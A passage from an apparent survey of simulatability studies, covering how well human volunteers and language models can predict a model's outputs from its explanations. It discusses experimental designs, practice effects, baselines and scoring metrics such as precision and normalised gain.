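The number of changed words doesn't predict the difficulty either. The added facts and the hypothetical questions both changed the text heavily, while the word substitutions changed only about a fifth of the words in the original question. Yet the volunteers found the added facts about as easy as the substitutions. Added facts often just state something GPT-4 would have taken into account anyway, but a hypothetical changes the situation the question is about.

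### Explanations that misled people

The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they saw explanations, a large increase given that their accuracy improved by only two points. Their written reasons give some idea of how this happened.

Explanations helped most when they contained a criterion that also applied to the edited question. One volunteer noted that GPT-4's explanation mentioned a programme offering free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and inferred that few US students are guaranteed lunch at school. For some other questions, people had already predicted correctly by expecting the answer to stay the same, and the explanation only confirmed their prediction. This may be one reason why people became more confident but not more accurate.

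In other cases, volunteers had predicted correctly using a simple rule, then changed their minds because the explanation seemed relevant. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work to be dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a plausible detail can distract people when it doesn't determine the model's answer.

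Sometimes the explanation doesn't make clear how the edit should affect the answer. In the example screen from Hong and Roth's instructions, GPT-4 is asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It answers no, explaining that the statues have a different shape and weight, that they are meant as awards, and that the game would probably damage them. In the edited question, the Oscars have been modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins, which removes the first reason and leaves the others. Because the explanation doesn't rank its reasons, a volunteer should predict yes if they think shape and weight were decisive, and no if they think the damage was.

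The instructions may also have caused some mistakes. In the written guidelines, Hong and Roth described the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the edited question, but the explanation on the example screen is about the original question and ends with "So the answer is no." A volunteer who took the guidelines literally could have read this as the answer to the edited question and copied it.

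### When the output is free text

Every output so far has been a choice between two options, but language models mostly produce longer text. People can't be expected to predict the exact wording of a news summary, for example. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether an explanation lets people narrow down what the output will contain.

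The subject model in the human evaluation was GPT-4 Turbo, which also did most of the preparation. It summarised a news article and explained in general terms what the summary should include. It then wrote three new articles to which the explanation should apply, split the explanation into separate points, and finally summarised the new articles.

One example in Limpijankit and colleagues' instructions is about a woman whose kidney donation to a stranger led to transplants for six patients. According to the explanation, the summary should cover the person's decision, the factors behind its success, the main outcomes and some statistics. The new article could be about the eradication of a type of polio. If it contains all four points, someone who believes the explanation should expect its summary to include them all.

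The people in this study didn't make predictions themselves. Student annotators marked whether each point of the explanation appeared in the new article, and then whether it appeared in the model's summary. Limpijankit and colleagues kept only the new articles that contained every point, and calculated a score that they call precision:

> precision = (points of the explanation found in the new output) ÷ (all points of the explanation)

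If the summary of the polio article mentions the decision, the factors and the outcomes but gives no statistics, precision is 3/4. The method assumes that a reader would expect exactly the points in the explanation and measures how often that reader would be right.

Limpijankit and colleagues also applied the method to medical advice, using patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website. Here GPT-4 Turbo sorted the points into patient details, which had to appear in the new question, and suggestions, which should appear in the new advice.

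For news summaries, precision was 0.81 when the model explained before summarising and 0.89 when it explained afterwards. For medical advice, it was 0.51 and 0.59. The explanations of the summaries also applied to a more varied set of new inputs. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe their behaviour better on tasks that mainly require a skill, such as picking out the main points of an article, than on tasks that depend heavily on stored knowledge. A small addition to a medical question can also change the advice completely. In their example, a person with chest pain during exercise adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement.

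The difference in scores may come partly from the style of explanation, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to keep its explanations of summaries abstract and its medical explanations specific. The study also had no condition without explanations, so a precision of 0.8 doesn't show that the explanations improved anyone's expectations. Almost any decent news summary mentions the key event, and a reader would expect that without being told.

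The medical results have further problems. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% for the summaries. In one case, it listed possible heat-induced asthma as a symptom, although the explanation had given it as a possible cause. Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained every patient detail they needed.

As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the original explanation while it wrote the new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They concluded that the low medical scores came from the model not following its own explanations rather than from a fault in the method. The check shows that the method can detect when a model follows an explanation. But a model that can see the explanation can repeat a point whether or not GPT-4 Turbo put that point in the right category, so the check doesn't rule out that sorting errors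 lowered the medical scores.

The summarisation task in this study is also closer to a forward test with new inputs chosen to suit the explanation, because those inputs aren't edits in the usual sense. An article about polio isn't a changed version of an article about a kidney donor, and they share only the general explanation that fits both. Choosing inputs this way favours the explanation, because the annotators never assessed the model on articles the explanation didn't cover.

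## Testing before and after the explanations

An accuracy score from people who have seen explanations can't alone show whether the explanations helped. Hong and Roth's volunteers correctly predicted 84% of GPT-4's answers to questions with a stronger or weaker word with its explanations, but they had already predicted 82% without them.

A baseline is also needed to detect explanations that don't help or that do harm. In one experiment, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had five language models predict how another language model would behave, first from a transcript alone and then from the transcript plus that model's explanation of its own behaviour. The explanations did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the model to explain itself, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident and specific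 but often wrong.

Researchers can measure the baseline by giving the same people a pre-test before the explanations and a post-test after them, or by comparing people who see explanations with a separate group who don't. Hase and Bansal tested the same people twice, and later experimenters, including Hong and Roth, followed their setup.

### The forward test in four phases

Hase and Bansal's forward test runs as follows:

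1. Participants study 16 inputs with the subject model's output and the true label for each, but without explanations.
2. In the pre-test, they predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they have.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. In the post-test, they predict the model's output for the same inputs as in the pre-test.

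Participants never see explanations of the test inputs.

With the toy loan model, one of the 16 examples could be the applicant with an income of 52,000 and a recent default, whom the model declines. A participant may miss the default and predict in the pre-test that the model will approve a different applicant who earns 61,000 and has also defaulted. When the participant returns to the example, a LIME explanation shows a large negative weight for the default. If the participant then changes the prediction for the second applicant to "decline", the explanation has helped them predict the model's decision on a new case.

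Hase and Bansal reused the 16 examples because new examples would have given participants more information about the model even without explanations. They reused the test inputs so that a difference in difficulty couldn't change the second score.

### The counterfactual test in two rounds

The counterfactual test has no separate learning phase. In the pre-test, participants get 32 inputs, or 16 if time is short. For each one, they see the true label, the subject model's output and an edited version of the input, and predict the model's output for the edited version. In the post-test, they get the same items again with an explanation of the model's output on the original input.

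Hase and Bansal generated the edits automatically. In records about people, they changed one to three features to random values. In film reviews, they swapped up to five words for words with similar uses. They made 10,000 variations of each input, ran the subject model on them, and picked one at random from those that produced the output they needed. The edited reviews often read strangely. For example, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Hase and Bansal accept that nobody would write such a review, but kept these items because they wanted to cover all of the model's possible behaviour, including its responses to odd inputs.

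### Four controls and the false results they prevent

Hase and Bansal built four controls into the tests. Each one removes a way to score well without understanding the model.

The test inputs were different from the explained inputs to prevent leakage. Otherwise, people could have read an answer off LIME's weights, for example.

Hase and Bansal measured unaided accuracy because people learn from examples without explanations and also bring their own expectations. Participants got about 70% of the forward items right in the pre-test, where random guessing would have scored 50%. An experimenter with only a post-test would have credited the explanations with those 20 points. They wrote that no earlier evaluation had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained. Chandrasekaran and colleagues came close in 2018, when some of their workers practised on images with heatmaps and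 others on images without them.

They used equal numbers of correct positive, incorrect positive, correct negative and incorrect negative outputs from the subject model, so that always giving the true label would score only 50%. The two subject models were right on 81% of the reviews and 83% of the records, so in a natural sample of reviews, always giving the true label would have scored 81%. No group averaged more than 66% on the reviews, even with explanations. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits flipped the output, so predicting that the output would stay the same also scores 50%.

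Participants may answer with the true label even when they are trying to predict the model's output. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) describes participants who fall back on their own beliefs when they can't work out how the model behaves. It proposes including low-quality models, whose outputs differ so much from what people believe that anyone who relies on those beliefs will score badly. Balancing the test inputs has a similar effect with a good model.

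Finally, they made participants answer every item. If an explanation gives a rule that covers only four of 32 test inputs, a participant who may abstain can score 100% by answering only those four. If the same participant has to guess the other 28, the expected score is 18 out of 32, or 56%. In their slides about the experiment, Hase and Bansal suggest penalising abstention as an alternative to forbidding it.

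They also gave everyone who worked with the same kind of data the same items, so that no explanation method could benefit from an easier set, but this made the results depend on relatively few items. Arora and colleagues later divided participants into five cohorts, each with its own test reviews, and accounted for differences between the cohorts in their analysis. This makes the results less likely to depend on a few unusual reviews.

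### Results from 39 tests

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations involve probabilities. They excluded two who did badly on a screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast. Ten of the remaining 29 came back for a second session with a different kind of data and explanation. The resulting 39 tests produced 2,166 responses, 1,103 on forward items and 1,063 on counterfactual items.

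Half of the experiment used excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The other half used tabular data on people's age, education, work and so on, from which another network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The study tested five explanation methods. LIME, Anchors and prototypes produce the weights, rules and similar examples described earlier. The decision boundary method finds a similar input with the opposite output, then shows the changes that lead to it one at a time, with the model's score after each step. The composite method combines the other four.

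The table gives the average unaided accuracy and, below it, the change in percentage points after people saw each kind of explanation. The left two columns combine both kinds of data, and the right two combine both tests. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Film reviews | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unaided accuracy** | 69.7% | 63.1% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
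| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | +1.0 | +11.3* |
| Anchors | +0.9 | +5.7 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototypes | −2.6 | +9.5* | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only two of the 20 changes were significant. Prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (p = .032), and LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.3 points (p = .014). No method made a significant difference on the forward test. The composite explanations, which combine the methods, gave no significant gain on any of the four measures.

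These results are less certain than their p-values suggest. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Hase and Bansal didn't report correcting for this, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction, which would require a p-value below .0025.

The small number of people is also a problem. There were ten combinations of explanation method and data, with about four tests each on average. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling both people and items to calculate their confidence intervals, which are therefore wide. LIME's true effect on forward accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of three points to a gain of 15. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so the forward results don't show that explanations are useless for predicting new cases.

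The prototype result is also harder to interpret because people who saw prototype explanations were apparently predicting a different model from everyone else. The other methods explain a network that has already been trained, but the prototype method is itself a network, which classifies an input by finding the most similar stored example. Its accuracy was similar, but it may have been easier or harder to predict.

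LIME's 11.3-point gain on tabular data covers the forward and counterfactual tests together. Hase and Bansal describe it as an improvement in both kinds of simulatability, but they didn't publish separate tabular figures for each test. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) nevertheless lists 70.7% without explanations and 81.9% with LIME as people's accuracy in the forward test. In the forward test alone, with text and tabular data combined, the gain from LIME was about half as large and not statistically significant.

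### Ratings didn't predict success

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating for both kinds of data. The composite explanations came second, although they improved accuracy by only 0.3 points on tabular data. Prototypes had the lowest average rating for tabular data, at 4.2, but were the only method with a significant gain on the counterfactual test.

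Hase and Bansal checked whether people were more likely to answer a counterfactual item correctly when they had rated its explanation higher. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. For tabular data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. They found no evidence that ratings predict success, but acknowledged that there could still be a relationship. The data are compatible with a gain of five points for each step on the scale, which would be quite large.

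*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) later found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. In the experiment, 189 people chose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. An online calculator supplied the correct answers. One group got no explanations. Another got useful ones, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The third got placebo explanations, which sounded relevant but added nothing, such as that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run.

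In the prediction test, people who had seen useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had seen placebos. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations, which suggests that satisfaction ratings can't replace a prediction test.

### Were the gains due to the explanations alone?

Hase and Bansal claim that any improvement in the forward post-test is "attributable only to the addition of explanations". They make nearly the same claim about the counterfactual test, where the explanations are the only difference between the materials in the two rounds. But by the second round, the participants had also done the task once already.

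Separating the two would have required some participants to repeat the whole cycle without explanations, but all ten combinations of method and data included them. The experiment therefore has a baseline for accuracy but none for improvement.

Practice could have helped people in several ways. In the forward test, they studied the 16 examples a second time, already knowing what kind of questions to expect. In the counterfactual test, every item shows an original input with the model's output, so people had seen only one example of the model's behaviour when they answered the first item of the pre-test, but up to 32 by the start of the post-test. They also had a second chance to think about each item. But practice could have hurt them if they grew tired or repeated their earlier answers.

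Some people may have seen explanations of the same model before the counterfactual pre-test, because they took the forward test first. There are too many responses for each person to have taken only one of the two tests, so most must have taken both. This earlier exposure would make the gain from explanations look smaller than it was.

Hase and Bansal considered regression to the mean, which happens when a group scores badly on the pre-test through bad luck and then improves because its luck returns to normal. They found that the largest gains came from groups that started above the average or at most 1.15 points below it, so bad luck on the pre-test is an unlikely explanation. But this check can't detect practice effects, because practice could also improve the scores of people who started well.

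Every group had the same amount of practice, so the average change across groups gives some idea of how large a practice effect could be. In the forward test, the average change across all five methods, weighted by the number of responses, was −0.1 points. Either practice had almost no effect, or the explanations did enough harm to cancel it out. In both cases, practice isn't masking a benefit from the explanations.

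In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, by about six points on average. Most of the explanations may have helped a little, or participants may have improved simply because they were taking the test a second time. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because no group repeated the test without explanations. Accuracy rose 9.5 points with prototypes, about four points more than the average gain with the other four methods. With so few participants, that four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

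Practice is a less likely explanation for LIME's result on tabular data. LIME's gain was about eight points larger than the average for the other methods on the same data, and the participants who saw those methods had practised just as much. The confidence intervals are still wide, but this result has better support than the other significant one.

Hong and Roth's experiment has the same gap. Accuracy rose by only two points, so practice can't have added much unless the explanations made people less accurate. But some of the large rise in the volunteers' confidence may have come from answering the same question a second time.

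### What people learn without explanations

Colin and colleagues criticised Hase and Bansal for always showing the same items first without explanations and then with them, because this order "creates learning effects that can heavily bias their results". They also objected to showing participants the true labels, which they thought served no purpose and could bias people. In their own experiment, each person belonged to only one group, and one of the groups never saw explanations. Its results show how much people improved from one round to the next without any help:

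| Image task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Leaves | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% |

In the husky task, the unaided group's accuracy rose by more than ten points between the first two rounds, about as much as the largest gain in Hase and Bansal's results. In the second round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps were 19.5 points ahead of the unaided group. Their lead over the unaided group's first-round accuracy would be 30 points, but about a third of that would be due to practice and extra examples.

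These figures probably overstate the practice effect in Hase and Bansal's forward test. Colin and colleagues gave people five new images with the model's outputs before each round, which gave them new information to learn from, whereas Hase and Bansal showed the same 16 examples again. The improvement also didn't always last, as accuracy in the husky and fox tasks fell in the third round.

Shymanski and colleagues also found that people improved without explanations. Participants saw the correct claiming age after each practice scenario. Those who never saw explanations were wrong by an average of 3.23 years in practice and 2.87 years on new test scenarios, an 11% fall. The average error of people who got useful explanations fell from 2.95 to 2.52 years, or 15%. Someone who tested only that group, before and after, might attribute the whole improvement to the explanations.

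The change between the sections doesn't isolate the explanations' effect, because this group was already reading explanations during practice and all groups may have tried harder in the test, the only section that paid a bonus. It is better to compare the groups' errors in the test, which were 2.52 and 2.87 years. That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .073), although people who had seen useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy.

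### Separate groups and their cost

When one group sees explanations and a separate group doesn't, practice and fatigue affect both in much the same way, so their effects largely cancel out. Researchers can also add a group that sees placebo explanations, and can test a new method later without repeating the whole experiment.

The drawback of using separate groups is that one may happen to contain more good guessers, so researchers need more people to average out differences in ability. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by testing the same people twice, since a good guesser was good in both rounds. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people in each group, and Shymanski and colleagues had 63.

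*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* includes an experiment in which groups of 20 people judged whether a model's output would increase if one input feature increased, a simple counterfactual question. People with LIME explanations got 69.4% right, compared with 48.6% for people without explanations, a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for the LIME group was still about 12 points either way, because many but not all of its members had learned to use the explanations. A gain of about five points, like those from LIME and Anchors in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, would be very hard to detect with groups of this size.

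Researchers can also combine the two designs. Every participant takes a pre-test and a post-test, but only some see explanations in between, while the rest study the same examples again without them. The effect of the explanations is then the difference between the two improvements:

> effect = (post-test − pre-test, with explanations) − (post-test − pre-test, without explanations)

If accuracy rises from 63% to 72% in the group that sees explanations and from 63% to 68% in the group that doesn't, the explanations account for four points of the nine-point gain and repeating the test accounts for the other five. The pre-test also shows whether the groups started at the same level.

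*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind, although its participants solved a task themselves instead of predicting a model. They worked without AI help, then with it, then without it again. Four groups received explanations and two were controls. If the explanations had taught people something lasting, those four groups should have improved more than the controls between the first task and the last. People did better while they had help, but when it was gone they did no better than at the start, and the groups with explanations did no better than the controls.

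Some researchers limit practice effects by withholding the answers to the test items. In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (2020), participants predicted a model's outputs for the same 12 images in a baseline round and in five further rounds, each with a new explanation. The experimenters never revealed the outputs or the true labels, so participants couldn't learn the answers between rounds. They could still get used to the task and the images, so any rise in accuracy over the six rounds wouldn't necessarily come from the explanations.

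## Turning predictions into a score

A simulation test produces a list of predictions and the subject model's actual outputs. Researchers summarise these with five main scores, which can rank the same explanations differently because they measure different things. In the table, an edit is "predictable" if the explanation implies an output for it.

| Score | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | correct predictions ÷ all predictions | How often can the predictor tell what the model will output? |
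| Simulation precision | correct predictions ÷ predictable edits | When an explanation implies an output, how often does the model produce it? |
| Simulation generality | 1 − average similarity between predictable edits | How varied are the inputs that the explanation covers? |
| Simulatability gain | accuracy with explanations − unaided accuracy | How much did the explanations add? |
| Normalised simulatability gain | gain ÷ (1 − unaided accuracy) | What share of the predictor's errors did the explanations remove? |

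### Raw accuracy and the copy strategy

The score of the copy strategy, which is to predict that the edited input gets the same output as the original, depends only on how many edits flip the output:

> accuracy of copying = 1 − share of edits that flip the output

Suppose a test of the toy loan model has 100 edited applicants. One predictor always predicts the model's original output for the unedited applicant. Another understands the model imperfectly and gets 75% of the items right, both when the edit flips the output and when it doesn't.

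| Predictor | 20% of edits flip | 50% of edits flip |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 80% | 50% |
| Understands imperfectly | 75% | 75% |

When 20% of the edits flip the output, the copier scores higher than the person who knows something about the model. An experimenter who can't balance the flips can instead report accuracy separately for edits that flip the output and edits that don't. The copier would then score 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, which makes the strategy obvious.

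### Precision and generality

Accuracy covers every item, including edits unrelated to the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), the source of the hummingbird and pea example, proposed two scores that exclude such edits. Researchers also cite the paper as 2024, the year it appeared at a conference.

In their example, a language model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says that penguins can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so the model's answer about bats doesn't count for or against the explanation.

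Chen and colleagues write h(x′) for the output that a person expects on an edited input x′ after reading the original input, the model's output and the explanation. If the person can't infer an output, h(x′) has the value ⊥, and x′ is unpredictable. C* is the set of edits that remain after removing the unpredictable ones, and M(x′) is the model's actual output:

> precision = (number of x′ in C* with h(x′) = M(x′)) ÷ (number of x′ in C*)

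Suppose an explanation is tested on ten edited inputs. The reader can infer the model's output for six of them, and five of those inferences are right. Precision is 5/6, or 0.83, and the other four inputs don't affect it. If the reader had to guess yes or no on those four, two guesses would be right on average, giving an average accuracy of 7/10.

A second explanation might make nine of the ten edits predictable, with seven predicted correctly. Its precision is lower, at 0.78, but its expected accuracy with a guess on the last edit is higher, at 0.75. Precision therefore needs to be reported with the share of edits that were predictable, just as it needs a second figure in a forward test that allows abstention.

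Generality measures how much the predictable edits differ from one another:

> generality = 1 − average similarity over all pairs of edits in C*

Chen and colleagues measured similarity in three ways: by the overlap in word sequences, by comparing numerical representations of the questions' meaning, and by dividing the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two. By the third method, ignoring common words such as "can", the questions "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. If these are the only predictable edits, generality is 0.67. Adding "Could a robin reach a rooftop?", which shares no words with the other two, lowers the average similarity to 1/9 and raises generality to 0.89.

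Generality doesn't depend on how many of the edited questions an explanation makes predictable, so one that covers two very different questions out of ten can score higher than one that covers nine similar ones.

### Simulation as logical entailment

Precision depends on which edits people judge predictable, and they disagree. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model says that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human, because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it wasn't, since it doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

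Chen and colleagues therefore asked annotators whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically implies an answer to the new question. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. The explanation "omnivores can eat meat" doesn't imply any answer about whether pigs can use chopsticks. Annotators had to follow the explanation even where it was false, and could use their general knowledge only to fill gaps.

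This rule makes the task clearer, but it doesn't fix the weakness in the dollar-bill question. A model that wrongly believes pigs aren't omnivores can give an answer the annotator didn't predict without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues accepted this because checking what the model believes about every new question would take too long.

The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the yes/no questions of StrategyQA. Each model explained its answers in two ways, by reasoning step by step before answering and by justifying the answer afterwards. The same two models also wrote ten new questions for each explanation. Three crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test judged whether the explanation let them predict the model's answer to each new question. They found that it did for about 59% of the questions, and the precision figures leave out the rest.

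In a second task, the models chose the more helpful of two replies to a post. GPT-4 made the predictions for this task because it agreed with the human annotators about as often as they agreed with one another.

| Precision (%) | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, justifying afterwards | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, justifying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
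| Choosing the more helpful reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Chen and colleagues considered a precision of about 80% low for questions with only two possible answers. In one failure, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mainly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. GPT-4's explanations were still more precise than GPT-3.5's on both tasks. Reasoning before the answer gave no clear advantage over justifying it afterwards, although Chen and colleagues had expected one.

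### Forced explanations and plausible ones

Chen and colleagues tested whether precision can detect bad explanations by taking StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and making it explain the answer it had rejected. Precision was 38.2% for these forced explanations and 83.4% for the normal ones. A score below 50% makes sense, because an argument for the wrong answer leads readers to expect other answers that the model won't give. The test shows that the method can detect a very large difference in quality, but gives little evidence about whether it can detect a small one.

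People also rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. For each question, Chen and colleagues compared the four explanations from the two models and two methods to see whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The average correlation was close to zero (+0.012 by one measure and +0.021 by another). They concluded that training models to produce explanations that people approve of may not make them more precise.

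They also argued that noise couldn't account for the result, because annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38. But each explanation's precision is estimated from only about six edits, so it is noisy too, and noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. The real relationship could be somewhat stronger than the measured correlation.

### What a score without a baseline leaves out

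Hong and Roth point out that Chen and colleagues ran their test only once, with explanations. A precision of 80% is 30 percentage points better than a coin flip, but readers might have made many of the same predictions without the explanations.

In one example from Chen and colleagues' instructions to the language models, a model's answer is that the Palace of Westminster can't tell the time in the dark, and its explanation is that buildings can't tell the time. The new question is whether the White House can tell the time. Nearly anyone would predict "no" without reading the explanation.

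In the other example, a model says that open-heart surgery wouldn't finish before a performance of *Swan Lake*, because the ballet lasts 45 minutes and a bypass operation takes three to six hours. The new question is whether someone could watch the ballet twice before the surgery ends. The explanation makes "yes" the obvious prediction, while a reader who knows the ballet usually lasts much longer than 45 minutes could easily have said "no".

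A correct prediction adds the same amount to precision whether or not the reader needed the explanation to make it. An 80% precision means that the explanations added two points if readers could predict 78% of the answers unaided, but 30 points if they could predict only 50%. The check with forced explanations doesn't measure this improvement, because it compares good explanations with bad ones rather than with no explanation. Hong and Roth's two-point gain on StrategyQA doesn't measure it directly either, because their volunteers had to predict every edit, including those for which the explanation was no help.

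For free text, Limpijankit and colleagues define the reader's expectation as a set of possible outputs, and count the expectation as correct if the set contains the model's output. They require this set to be much smaller than the set of all possible outputs, because a vague expectation would almost always be correct.

### Simulatability gain

Simulatability gain, the change in accuracy that Hase and Bansal reported, can be measured for any output that the experimenter can score. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* applies it to short written answers. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A language model predicted their answers to 1,204 new questions about the same passages, first without an explanation and then with one.

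The study uses two ways of marking. Under exact match, a prediction scores 1 if it is the same as the model's answer after minor differences in form have been removed, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the model answers "Office of Western Medicine" and the predictor says "Western Medicine", exact match gives 0. For F1, both of the predicted words are right (2/2), but they cover only half of the answer (2/4):

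> F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Step-by-step reasoning raised exact match by 18 to 24 points, depending on the subject model. Naming the sentence that most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points. Justifications written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points, and naming the most influential word made almost no difference.

An explanation can produce a gain without revealing anything specific to the subject model. When the predictor used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3's own answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage or task that applied to all the models.

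The copy strategy can also produce a gain. Suppose people guess at random in the pre-test and score 50%. They learn nothing from the explanations, but after seeing them, they decide that edits probably don't change the model's output often, and start copying. If 20% of the edits flip the output, accuracy rises to 80%, a gain of 30 points. If half of the edits flip it, the gain is zero.

### Normalised simulatability gain

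A predictor who is right 95% of the time without help can gain at most five points, however good the explanations are. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

> normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − unaided accuracy) ÷ (1 − unaided accuracy)

A score of 1 means the explanations led to perfect predictions, and 0 means they made no difference. A rise in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79 gives a score of 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives 0.03/0.10 = 0.30, because in both cases the explanations removed 30% of the errors.

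The second result is much less reliable. With 100 test items, errors fell from ten to seven. Two more errors in the second round would have cut the normalised gain from 0.30 to 0.10, whereas in the first case they would have cut it only to 0.23. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the standard error is about 0.17 for the first result and 0.33 for the second, which is larger than the second result itself. Mayne and colleagues also warn about small denominators.

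The score also has no fixed lower limit, although it can't exceed 1. A fall in accuracy from 0.50 to 0.45 gives a score of −0.10, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 gives −0.50. Averaging normalised gains over several tests can therefore let one bad result on an easy test outweigh several good ones. The score is undefined if unaided accuracy is perfect.

Dividing by 1 minus unaided accuracy also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which it isn't when a model's answers vary between runs. *Would this change your answer?* reports only the plain gain and treats the highest achievable score as unknown, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running the model.

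Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by running them repeatedly and scoring an ideal predictor that always gives the model's most common answer. Its normalised gain would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The gains measured with the models' explanations were almost equal, at 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but Qwen's was 46% of its limit and Gemma's was 38%.

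### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues used normalised gain to measure how well 18 language models explain their own decisions. The models, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, made and explained binary predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease.

The test had 7,000 pairs of similar cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Five contain records of real people, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income and bank marketing. The sixth contains synthetic employee records, and the seventh contains generated dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Five language models predicted each answer with and without the explanation, and Mayne and colleagues averaged their accuracy. Because all the predictors were language models, the results don't show how much the explanations would help people.

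Explanations improved average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows eight of the models, and its last column gives the share of pairs for which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Subject model | Unaided accuracy (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) | All five wrong (%) |
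|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 10.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 | 5.8 |

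GPT-5 nano had a larger gain than GPT-5.2 but a smaller normalised gain, because predictors found GPT-5.2 easier to predict without help. The difference is small enough to be noise. The smallest models did worst on both scores, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently score higher. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, had the highest normalised gain.

The measured gain from explanations depends heavily on the baseline for Qwen 3 0.6B. In the main test, where baseline predictors saw the original case and the model's answer, it had the smallest gain of its family. In a further test on the Qwen models, where baseline predictors saw only the new case, it had the largest. The model gave nearly the same answer to every case in a dataset, so predictors in the main test could learn a lot from one example, and the explanation added little.

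### Where the gain came from

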